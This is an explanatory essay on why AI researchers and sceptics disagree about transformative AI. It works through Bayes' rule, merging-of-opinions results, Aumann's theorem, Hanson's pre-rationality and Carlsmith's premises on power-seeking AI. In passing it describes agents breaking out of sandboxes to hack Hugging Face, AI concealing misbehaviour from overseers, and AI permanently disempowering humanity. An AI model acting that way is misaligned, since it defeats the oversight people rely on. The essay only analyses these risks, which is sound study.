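# How prior probabilities drive the disagreement between AI researchers and sceptics over transformative AI

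## Who disagrees about transformative AI, and what a prior probability is

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Specialists who read the same papers and use the same systems give very different probabilities for whether such AI is coming, how soon, and whether it would endanger the people who build it. They disagree partly because they started with different prior probabilities. A prior probability, or prior, is how likely a person thinks a claim is before weighing a given piece of evidence.

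In October 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Eleven days later, in Seoul, he said that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule people, because AI improves gradually across many fields. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) contrasted his remarks with warnings from Amodei and from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI may prove uncontrollable.

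That looks like a disagreement about one thing. People who argue about advanced AI usually have four questions in play, though, and they slide between them:

1. Can a machine be intelligent at all?
2. If it can, when will machines match people across most cognitive work? (The usual name for AI of that kind is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary.)
3. How far past people could machines go, and how quickly?
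4. Would the result be a catastrophe?

A person can doubt one of these and accept another. LeCun doubts that AI will suddenly leap past human ability or cause a catastrophe, but he thinks machines can become much more capable. His new company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", systems that learn about the physical world rather than about language, and he expects them to replace today's language models at the centre of the field (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*).

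Other people differ only about dates. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at the research group Epoch AI, set out their differences in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a long podcast. By the account in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AI to drive substantial economic growth within 10 to 15 years and Erdil expected to wait 30 to 35 years or more, while neither doubted that AGI would come. (The person who posted the summary had not heard the recording and did not vouch for it, so the figures are second-hand.)

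### Two camps, and what divides them

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, sorts participants in the debate by whether they think AI will transform society. The classification doesn't depend on whether they expect the change to be good or bad, so an enthusiast eager for AGI and a researcher who fears extinction are both "transformationalists". The "skeptics" are a looser group who share little beyond doubt that AI can or will live up to expectations.

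Each camp has a strong and a weak variant. Strong transformationalists hold that radical change is inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, claimed in 1983 to be more certain that a technological "singularity" would arrive than of how it would happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a mechanism, arguing that each technology grows fast and then flattens out in an S-shaped curve, but a steeper curve always follows, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Weak transformationalists think radical change is likely but not inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to shape elite opinion on AI risk, had earlier made this outcome depend on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions were probable but not guaranteed.

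Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but with different curves. Theodore Modis, whose early data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve takes to level off. Strong skeptics doubt long-range forecasting itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden rejects this kind of long-term thinking, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

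So "strong" means certainty about the future in one camp and refusal to forecast it in the other. This can make the camps' probabilities hard to compare, because a strong skeptic may not offer one. But that skeptic still has to decide how much effort to spend preparing for AGI, and the decision implies a rough probability.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that they regard as beyond scientific proof. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it if it did. They read the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as holding that something in the biological process makes non-biological intelligence impossible. The second is how much history a forecaster may use. Kurzweil extends his curve back to the Big Bang, while most economists look at decades. The third is the shape of technological progress, which Fisher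 and Severini model as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, and growth stays steady if innovations keep pace. If innovations pull ahead, each one makes the next easier and growth keeps accelerating. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which supports the sceptics on this question.

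"Beyond proof" seems too strong, because people can check a forecast based on someone's view of history once enough time has passed. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini themselves report that about 92% of Americans are now online.

Their other main conclusion is that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, because expecting AGI soon requires believing that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that history's long-run pattern will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The last belief is not really necessary, because progress that followed an S-curve and levelled off well above human ability would still transform the world.

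The economic case for doubt has since had a partial test. Acemoglu argued that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, AI has to learn from what humans do and so will not outdo them. 박 reported that LeCun said in Seoul that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software. A computer can often check the answers in those two fields, so the exception roughly fits Acemoglu's distinction. It is still a large exception, because AI systems are themselves software.

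### Researchers on both sides

The disagreement over transformative AI only roughly divides AI researchers from doubters outside the field, and at times the sides have been nearly reversed. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that the vast majority of his colleagues in universities and industry were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. After the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out his worries about AI in *Superintelligence*, one prominent complaint came from Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who did not share them. Etzioni objected that Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers, then conducted his own survey to refute him. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, argued that Etzioni had not addressed the explanation that made the book influential.

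Ernie Davis is another sceptic from inside the field. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, from August 2019, he discussed his disagreements with Bostrom, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. These disagreements included whether greater intelligence brings greater power, and how hard it is to design a system that people can turn off.

Eminent researchers disagree too. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Hinton signed the 2023 statement that warned of extinction from AI, and Bengio is also worried. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests asking about better-defined events that could lead to a catastrophe instead of trying to guess its chance directly. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being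 "mildly depressed". If he is even partly right, more technical knowledge will not end the disagreement by itself.

### Kruel's interviews

The dispute is older than today's systems. From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed questions to academics and posted their answers on the community blog LessWrong. IIIM's *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* introduces him as a self-proclaimed transhumanist and skeptic. Gyrodiot (2020) collected the posts in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. Kruel asked by what years roughly human-level AI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming no global catastrophe prevented it. He also asked how likely such an AI was to modify itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years, and how likely human extinction was if people built a self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe.

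Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, and Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, answered questions in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*. Michael Littman, who works on machines that learn from reward, did so in Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*.

| | Human-level AI 10% / 50% / 90% likely by | Far past humans within five years of that | Human extinction from AI |
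|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Littman | 2050 / 2062 / 2112 | 1% | "epsilon" (nearly zero) |
| Bentley | No date; the phrase is "largely meaningless" | "It won't happen" | Extremely unlikely |

Nilsson and Littman are only twelve years apart on when human-level AI becomes as likely as not, and both consider the risk of extinction close to negligible. They disagree about how fast AI's intelligence could grow. Littman did not think introspection could "turbocharge" intelligence, because getting smarter requires trying things in the real world, which takes time. Nilsson gave even odds to a leap within days. His own standard was whether AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, which may be easier to meet than the one Littman had in mind.

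One reader of the interview found Nilsson's answers hard to reconcile. Nilsson gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2100 and a 90% chance that superhuman AI would follow, which makes superhuman AI about 80% likely this century or shortly after. He also put the overall risk of extinction at 0.01%, so superhuman AI, if built, would have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of ending humanity. Nilsson could consistently believe that, but it is a strong belief about danger, and nothing he said about dates or growth supports it.

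Bentley's scepticism about machine intelligence came from biology. The human brain is the product of billions of years of evolution, and he thought an artificial brain would need a very similar history to resemble it. Readers of the Littman interview drew nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. Bentley did see one danger, that people might rely too much on AI so stupid that it kills them by accident.

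These answers are not a survey. Some of the people Kruel wrote to had not replied, and Marvin Minsky, the first he approached, never did. Littman, who had once polled his own colleagues at Princeton, thought one learned more from such polls about the researchers' state of mind than about the future. His 10% date, 2050, came from a half-joking exercise in which he plotted how fast algorithms for a famously hard logic problem were improving and extended the line until the problem became easy. For a study of priors, the researchers' state of mind is the interesting part, and Littman's has changed little. In jefftk's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he still expected machines as smart as humans eventually, but very far off, and saw little value in work on long-term risk. In Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he said that people are in charge and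 programs are not.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Bayes' rule describes how a starting belief and new evidence ought to combine. It needs two terms besides the prior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior probability is how likely a person takes the claim to be after weighing the evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

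posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone in a windowless office thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining, and a colleague walks in with a wet coat. People arrive with wet coats 60% of the time when it rains and 3% of the time when it does not (because of a burst pipe, for example). The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become posterior odds of 20 to 4, or about 83%. In a desert town where the chance of rain that day was 1%, the same wet coat would change the odds from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, or about 17%. Both office workers have reasoned correctly, but the one in the desert should still think rain is unlikely.

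People arguing about AI often accept that something happened but deny that it matters, and the rule gives this a precise meaning. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked the platform Hugging Face. According to De Agostini, LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain such agents, and said the agents had done exactly what they were instructed to do. If he is right, the badly designed sandboxes would have led to the incident whether or not advanced AI is uncontrollable. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so multiplying the prior odds by it leaves them almost unchanged. Someone who thinks the incident is much more probable in a world where AI resists control will assign a higher ratio and become more worried.

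A prior differs from a prejudice because it usually includes much earlier evidence. It is prior only to the evidence under discussion, and the posterior after one observation becomes the prior for the next. David Plaisted, a computer scientist who also answered Kruel, declined to name a date for human-level AI because it always seems to come later than people expect. His prior came from a record of missed predictions, much as Bentley's came from the history of life.

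Odds also show how far apart two people are. On whether human-level AI would far surpass humans within five years, Littman's 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and Nilsson's 90% is odds of 9 to 1. To reach Nilsson's estimate, Littman would need evidence 891 times as probable if this was going to happen as if it was not, and it is hard to think of any evidence available in 2011 that came close.

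## Why people with different priors can see the same evidence and stay apart

Littman's and Nilsson's odds differed by a factor of 891, which is an extreme case. A smaller difference in priors can still keep two people in disagreement for years, even if they accept the same facts and agree on what those facts mean. Suppose Ruth assigns a prior probability of 20%, and Tom 0.1%, to the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting collapse) by 2070. An AI company then publishes a worrying test result, and both judge it ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

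Multiplying Ruth's prior odds of 1 to 4 by ten gives 10 to 4, or about 71%. Tom's prior odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, or about 1%. Ruth now thinks catastrophe more likely than not, while Tom still thinks it very unlikely, and neither has made a mistake.

Whether they have moved closer depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to about 70. Ruth's probability was 200 times Tom's and is now 72 times his. The ratio of their odds is still about 250, because both multiplied their odds by ten. The odds ratio is the best measure of the disagreement, but percentage points are closer to what people act on, and Ruth and Tom will now want very different laws. Tom would need evidence with a total likelihood ratio of about 250 (999 divided by 4) to reach the 20% where Ruth began.

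Suppose more results arrive, each independent of the others and each again ten times as probable if the claim is true.

| Results so far | Combined likelihood ratio | Ruth | Tom | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 71.4% | 1.0% | 70.4 |
| 2 | 100 | 96.2% | 9.1% | 87.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 49.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.96% | 90.9% | 9.0 |

The gap is widest at a combined ratio of about 63, the square root of 4 × 999, where Ruth is at 94% and Tom at 6%. At higher ratios, Ruth's probability can rise only a little further, so Tom's catches up. However, four independent results of this strength would be hard to get. Ten articles about one incident count as one result, and two tests by the same team may share a flaw.

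With these priors, evidence against the claim brings Ruth and Tom closer together. One reassuring result, ten times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, takes Ruth from 20% to 2.4% and Tom from 0.1% to 0.01%, and for most purposes they now agree. Alarming results have the opposite effect at first, so if sceptics and worried experts drift apart during a run of alarming news, that alone doesn't show that either side has stopped reasoning.

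### When shared evidence does bring people together

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem, reassuring to many statisticians, about two people who start with different priors and watch the same endless stream of evidence. Under certain conditions, each person is certain beforehand that their probabilities will end up arbitrarily close together. Nielsen and Stewart set out these conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. The evidence must keep accumulating and eventually settle every question at issue. The priors must also meet a condition called absolute continuity, which means that if one person gives something a probability of zero, the other must too. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this as agreement on which events are possible.

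Coin flips show the process at work. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, simulates a sceptic who expects heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects it 89% of the time. The coin in fact lands heads 65% of the time. After one flip that lands heads, the sceptic moves to 20% and the optimist to 90%, so they are still 70 points apart. After 600 flips, 386 of them heads, the sceptic expects heads on the next flip with a probability of 63.5% and the optimist 64.7%. Even then they have not fully merged, because there is still some statement about the coin on which they differ by 23 points. (Strictly, a companion result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, covers a coin with a fixed bias like this one.)

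Ruth and Tom have no equivalent of the 600 coin flips, because AI will either cause a catastrophe by 2070 or it will not, and nobody can rerun the century to count how often it happens. They can watch related events, such as test results and accidents, but people disagree about how those events bear on the question. In the coin example, the sceptic and the optimist agree exactly on how probable heads is for any given bias. The theorem also describes what happens as evidence grows without limit, and does not guarantee agreement by any particular date. If the claim were that AGI will arrive by 2040, Ruth and Tom would certainly agree in 2041, but they could disagree by any amount until then. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would survive to agree that it had happened.

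Nielsen and Stewart also object that rationality does not require absolute continuity. The condition assumes a good deal of initial agreement, which a community of inquirers may not have. They prove that under a slightly weaker condition, a person must be certain of ending in either consensus or polarisation, but cannot rule out polarisation. The original theorem also shows only that each person is certain their opinions will converge, not that they will. The philosopher Clark Glymour made the same point about a related theorem on Bayesians converging to the truth.

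With a finite amount of evidence, two people can even move in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts and an election in which two parties each have two candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who has won the two primaries. The 42% expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 33%, while the other thinks it has chosen the strongest candidate in the race and raises the estimate to 67%. In general, the same evidence moves two people in opposite directions exactly when one gives it a likelihood ratio below 1 and the other a ratio above 1.

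People with different priors can even agree on the probability of a claim and then move apart when they see the same evidence. Suppose Ruth gives a disputed statement a 90% probability and Tom gives it 10%, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. Both think it 50% likely that the statement and the coin will "match", meaning that the statement is true and the coin lands heads, or the statement is false and the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, a match requires the statement to be true, so Ruth now thinks a match is 90% likely and Tom thinks it is 10% likely. The toss gave them no evidence about the statement, but it exposed their existing disagreement about it. Something similar can happen when a new AI system appears and two people who gave the same overall forecast discover that they had different reasons for it.

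Psychologists used to treat it as proof of irrationality when people moved further apart after seeing the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues showed the same conflicting studies on the death penalty to supporters and opponents, and each group became more convinced of its existing view. Lee Ross and Craig Anderson wrote that no normative strategy for handling evidence could produce this result. The example of the polling experts shows that a normative strategy can, although it doesn't prove that Lord's subjects were using one.

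### Priors of zero and one

If someone starts with a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, no evidence can change it. Prior odds of 0 to 1 stay at 0 to 1 whatever the likelihood ratio, and the same arithmetic applies to 100%. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to avoid both values except for logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

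The rule matters for the merging theorem because the most common way to break the theorem's condition is for one person to assign zero probability to something another considers possible. In the AI debate, a flat "it won't happen" about human extinction breaks the rule if taken literally, while Littman's estimate of "epsilon" does not.

Someone can obey the rule and still be almost impossible to persuade. A person who puts catastrophe at one in a billion would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 250 million to reach Ruth's starting point, so for most practical purposes they are as immovable as someone at zero. The rule also can't be followed everywhere. Someone who thinks a coin is fair must give every particular infinite sequence of heads and tails a probability of zero, although one of those sequences will occur. The rule is useful for a plain yes-or-no question like Ruth and Tom's,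 where it works best as a prompt to ask what evidence would change a probability and whether that evidence could ever appear.

### Aumann's theorem

So far Ruth and Tom have shared evidence and differed in their priors. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann considered the reverse case, in which two people share a prior but hold different private information. He proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

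The proof starts with M, everything that is common knowledge between Ruth and Tom. M leaves open several possibilities for what Ruth has privately learned. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, r, in each possibility. The claim therefore has probability r in M as a whole. The same reasoning about Tom's private information gives the claim probability t in M as a whole. Ruth and Tom share a prior, which gives the claim only one probability in M, so r and t must be equal.

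The theorem is surprising because people disagree openly all the time. Someone who accepts it can conclude that most people don't share a prior, as the economist Stephen Morris did. Morris (1995) also asked why economists let everyone have their own tastes but want everyone to start from the same probabilities. On this reading, Ruth and Tom's open disagreement is consistent with the theorem, because their priors differ.

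The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks that conclusion too quick. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists four assumptions that Aumann's proof needs and his statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge:

- which prior the two people share,
- that each of them updates by Bayes' rule,
- that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and
- that each of them updates only on things that are true.

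Weakening any one of these assumptions means that two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. For example, two scientists with the same training may have the same prior without either being sure of it.

Lederman's point makes it harder to tell what caused an open disagreement. If a sceptic and a worried expert have argued for years and neither has budged, the cause may be different priors, private information that neither has managed to convey, or doubt about whether the other person updates properly. Aumann's theorem doesn't show which one is responsible. The third cause looks common in disagreements about AI, since LeCun called Amodei "deluded".

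### Hanson's argument about where priors come from

Suppose Ruth and Tom have pooled all their information and still disagree. Many Bayesians would say that they simply have different priors and that nothing more can be said. But the economist Robin Hanson argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that people cannot reasonably hold different priors unless they also disagree about where those priors came from.

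In "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes", Robin Hanson imagines learning that you believe fleas sing only because an experimenter altered your brain. It would seem irrational to go on believing it. He then considers beliefs shaped by ordinary heredity. If you inherited a gene that makes people optimists and your sister did not, the difference between you comes from a genetic lottery that has nothing to do with whether optimism is warranted.

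To make this exact, Hanson imagines each person at an earlier stage, before nature has handed out any priors. At that stage a person has a "pre-prior", which includes beliefs about how people come to have the priors they do. His condition, which he calls pre-rationality, ties the two together:

pre-prior probability of an event, given that nature assigned everyone these particular priors = the person's actual prior probability of that event

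Ruth should treat "I was born with this prior" as information, and her prior should be what she would believe after taking that information into account. So if the event is just as likely with Ruth's and Tom's actual priors as it would be if nature had swapped them, the two priors must give the event the same probability. Hanson's example is two astronomers with the same data, one of whom believes the universe is finite and the other that it is infinite. Each has to believe that their own prior would have been different if the universe were different, and that the other's prior is related to the truth only to the extent that it varies with their own. Genes cannot give either astronomer that advantage, because they are unconnected to the size of the universe.

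Hanson's argument applies to both camps in the AI debate. If Hinton is more worried than LeCun partly because he is mildly depressed, Hanson's condition requires Hinton to discount that part of his worry, unless he thinks people are more prone to depression in worlds where AI is dangerous. Likewise, a sceptic who is less worried partly because they are cheerful has to discount that part of their confidence.

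The argument covers less of this debate than it first seems to, however, because most of what people call a prior here isn't one in Hanson's sense. The record of missed predictions behind Plaisted's doubts, for example, is information he could show to anyone. Hanson's condition applies only to the differences that remain once people have shared such information. To apply it in practice, people need to explain where their probabilities came from, so that they can share any evidence behind them and discard whatever is due to accident.

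Critics have attacked Hanson's pre-rationality condition itself. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, described a robot whose programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third. Pre-rationality would require the robot to treat the programmer's flip as evidence about all other coins, which is absurd. Hanson answered that he was not assuming a rational creator and only meant that people should consider the information in how they were made. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post that reviews the exchange, the AI researcher Abram Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with a robot that knows its belief came from a coin flip and keeps it anyway. But the robot breaks no law of probability, and Demski has no account of how it should correct itself.

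Wei Dai's second complaint was that Hanson defines the ideal without saying how anyone could reach it. Hanson replied that a complete method for becoming rational is too much to ask, and that he was adding one constraint to a list. According to a comment under Demski's post, Yudkowsky thinks every chain of justification ends somewhere, so finding a bias in the process that produced your prior does not oblige you to give up that prior or adopt the average opinion.

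The robot seems to me a good reason to reject pre-rationality as a law of logic.

 

The argument is still a useful test, because people can ask whether they would defend the same probability if chance had given them the other side's temperament and teachers. Few people have taken the argument up. Twelve years after publishing it, Hanson reported in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that the paper had been rejected eight times before publication and cited by only 17 works since.

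### Trust in the source

Ruth and Tom agreed that the company's test result had a likelihood ratio of 10. People often can't agree even on that, because they have only somebody's report of the result. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this central to his explanation of why opinions diverge, which starts from an experiment in extrasensory perception (*Probability Theory*, 2003). Readers of such a study learn only that a researcher says a woman guessed cards by telepathy under strict controls. A reader who finds telepathy less likely than error or deceit will think it most likely that someone made a mistake or lied.

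Another of his examples, which XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* retells, has a Mr N going on television to claim that a common drug is unsafe. A simple model in the same spirit shows how much depends on trust. Suppose a source is either reliable, in which case it gives a warning only if the warning is true, or unreliable, in which case it gives the warning regardless. If a listener's trust is the probability that the source is reliable, then

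likelihood ratio of the warning = 1 ÷ (1 − trust)

Two people who both start with a probability of 20% can hear the same warning and end far apart if one trusts the source at 90% and the other at 10%. The likelihood ratio is 10 for the first person and about 1.1 for the second, so they end at 71% and 22%.

The warning also changes how much people trust the source. Suppose Ruth and Tom both trust it at 90%. After the warning, Ruth, who began with a 20% belief in the claim, trusts the source at 64%. Tom, who began at 0.1%, trusts it at under 1%, because he thought the source was far more likely to be unreliable than the claim was to be true. In this model, hearing the same source repeat the warning adds nothing, so Tom's belief in the claim stays at 1%. He would have to trust a single source at 99.6% beforehand for its warning to raise his belief to 20%.

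A claim can lower a listener's belief in it if the listener thinks the source is more likely to make it when it is false. Someone might suspect, for example, that AI companies talk about extinction mainly when their products are disappointing and they need to sound powerful. For that person, a warning from Altman or Amodei has a likelihood ratio below 1 and moves their probability away from Ruth's. A reader of the blog that reproduced Jaynes's passage objected that even a liar's claim should never lower anyone's belief in it, since a liar is still slightly more likely to make the claim if it is true. That holds in the simple model, where Tom's probability does rise a little, but not for a listener who distrusts the source in this way.

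Jaynes thought scientists avoid this problem because they trust one another's experiments. He considered that trust justified, believing that only about one reported experiment in a decade later proves wrong. The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted that estimate with dismay in *Ed Jaynes outta control* (2017), and it is far too generous. Such trust is harder to justify in AI than in most sciences, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the systems being tested. Jaynes contrasted science with politics, where people expect every speaker to have a motive, and the argument about AI now has elements of both.

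### Long arguments and Carlsmith's six premises

People also differ in how much they trust an argument, and the case for AI catastrophe is often a long one. The best-known attempt to put numbers on it is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He breaks the case into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each one a probability on the assumption that the premises before it are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of all six. The columns for Ruth and Tom below are invented to show how their priors might look in the same form.

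| Premise | Carlsmith | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for those plans | 65% | 85% | 40% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 60% | 15% |
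| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 35% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| All six | about 5% | 20% | 0.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation, which is somewhat broader than extinction or collapse. He called his numbers unstable and asked readers not to rely on them heavily. When he used low and high guesses for the premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

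Tom reaches 0.1% by being moderately more doubtful than Ruth at every step, without giving any extreme answers. He never goes below 10%, and he thinks Carlsmith is more likely right than wrong on two of the six premises. His largest single difference from Ruth, on premise 5, is a factor of 6, while their final estimates differ by a factor of 200.

Critics on the worried side say that this method understates risk. Yudkowsky's name for the error is the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith takes the charge seriously and describes three ways it could apply to him:

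- People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the world is one in which controlling them turned out to be hard, and premise 5 deserves a higher number than it would get on an ordinary day.
- People dislike giving any premise a very high probability, so adding premises drags the total down. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%.
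- Catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true. People might build such systems out of curiosity, for instance, with no strong incentive. His product is therefore a lower bound, and he would add a point or two for this.

Small errors of this kind compound. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases his overall estimate from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to just under 2%.

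He also argues in his defence that some outcomes really do need many things to go a certain way, and that an argument in one or two steps can hide this. As a check, he rewrote his case with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was by then used to thinking in six premises.

Sceptics object, conversely, that long, detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, so a six-step argument deserves less weight than the product of its probabilities implies. Carlsmith's own scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he had a background sense that visions of that type are generally wrong. He added that his friends and colleagues were already worried about AI, which would bias his judgement in ways he could not fully correct.

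Sceptics are in effect claiming that the argument's existence has a low likelihood ratio, because clever people can write persuasive cases for false conclusions. If they could write one this good for nearly every true doomsday claim and for half of all false ones, the ratio is about 2, and Tom's estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If they could do so for only one false claim in twenty, the ratio is about 20, and his estimate rises to 2%. Nobody knows the right ratio, and studies that brought sceptics and worried experts together have found that the two groups differ measurably in how much they trust such arguments.

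Both charges have some merit, but the sceptics' charge does less to justify a very low probability. The number of steps depends on how the writer frames the argument. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so any one of them failing is enough for safety. A writer who instead listed every route to disaster that people would have to block would make safety look unlikely. The poor record of long arguments is a good reason to distrust a confident 90%, but it gives much less support to a confident 0.1%, which is also a precise claim about a future people have little experience of.

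The charge of understatement shows that Carlsmith's 5% may be too low, but not that the true probability is high. The remedy is to reassess each premise separately as evidence comes in. Someone who became certain of premises 1 and 2 but kept his other numbers would arrive at about 10%. Companies now sell AI agents, which already makes premise 2 look more likely than the 80% he gave it.

### When an abstract prior decides the argument

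In 2026 Noah Birnbaum described an argument with a friend who expected advanced AI to take longer than he did. They normally agreed on such questions, but this time they disagreed about one specific claim after another. Birnbaum came to think that his friend had a strong prior against his conclusion, too abstract for any particular fact to count against it, and that this prior was deciding each smaller dispute without either of them noticing. Tom's column in Carlsmith's table shows how that could look. A general feeling that such things don't happen could slightly affect his estimate for each of six premises, even though each estimate sounds like a separate judgement.

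Birnbaum thought this could be reasonable. If you have good grounds for doubting a conclusion and can't fault an argument for it, it makes sense to suspect a flaw you haven't found. Most people rightly react this way to a proof that 1 equals 2. A prior about when AI will arrive also supports many other beliefs, about careers, savings and politics, and it is sensible not to overturn them all after one conversation. From the outside, though, this looks the same as motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports.

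The philosophical post *Polarization and disagreement* separates motivated reasoning from another fault, in which background beliefs have too much influence on how someone reads new evidence. Background beliefs should have some influence, so it is hard to say how much is too much. Bayes' rule partly answers this by allowing a prior to count only once.

Tom began with a probability of 0.1% and 90% trust in the source of the warning. Hearing the warning correctly raised his probability to 1% and lowered his trust to below 1%. But if he then decided that such an unreliable source could be ignored, and recalculated the likelihood ratio from his new, lower trust, the ratio would be 1.01 and he would be back at 0.1%. He would have used his prior twice, first to discredit the source and then to dismiss what it said. If he does this with every piece of evidence, his probability will never move, and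 each dismissal will seem justified to him.

Other signs are easier to spot in conversation. If Tom doubts that companies have strong incentives to build AI agents when the topic is catastrophe, but takes it for granted when he is buying shares, he is choosing his premises to suit his conclusion. It also counts against him if he accepts a six-step argument without scrutiny when he already believes the conclusion. A person whose resistance is reasonable can usually say what they would expect to see if they were wrong, and roughly how much it would change their view, which is why some people prefer to exchange likelihood ratios rather than final probabilities.

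Ruth can make the same mistake. Carlsmith argued that more capable systems may misbehave less visibly because they are better at predicting what people will catch, so a few quiet years need not mean that the problem has gone away. That is a fair reason for Ruth to take only modest comfort from quiet years, but it doesn't justify taking none while treating every incident as alarming. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious incident in the next five years if her claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. An incident then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises her probability from 20% to 71%. Five years without one has a likelihood ratio of 50 to 95, so she has to lower her probability from 20% to about 12%.

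## Setting a starting probability from base rates and historical comparisons

Ruth's 20% and Tom's 0.1% were invented. The usual advice for choosing a real starting probability is to ask how often similar things have happened before. Forecasters call the similar cases a reference class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate. Nobody has built AGI, so the most obvious record is a long run of failures, which an old rule can turn into a probability.

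### Laplace's rule of succession

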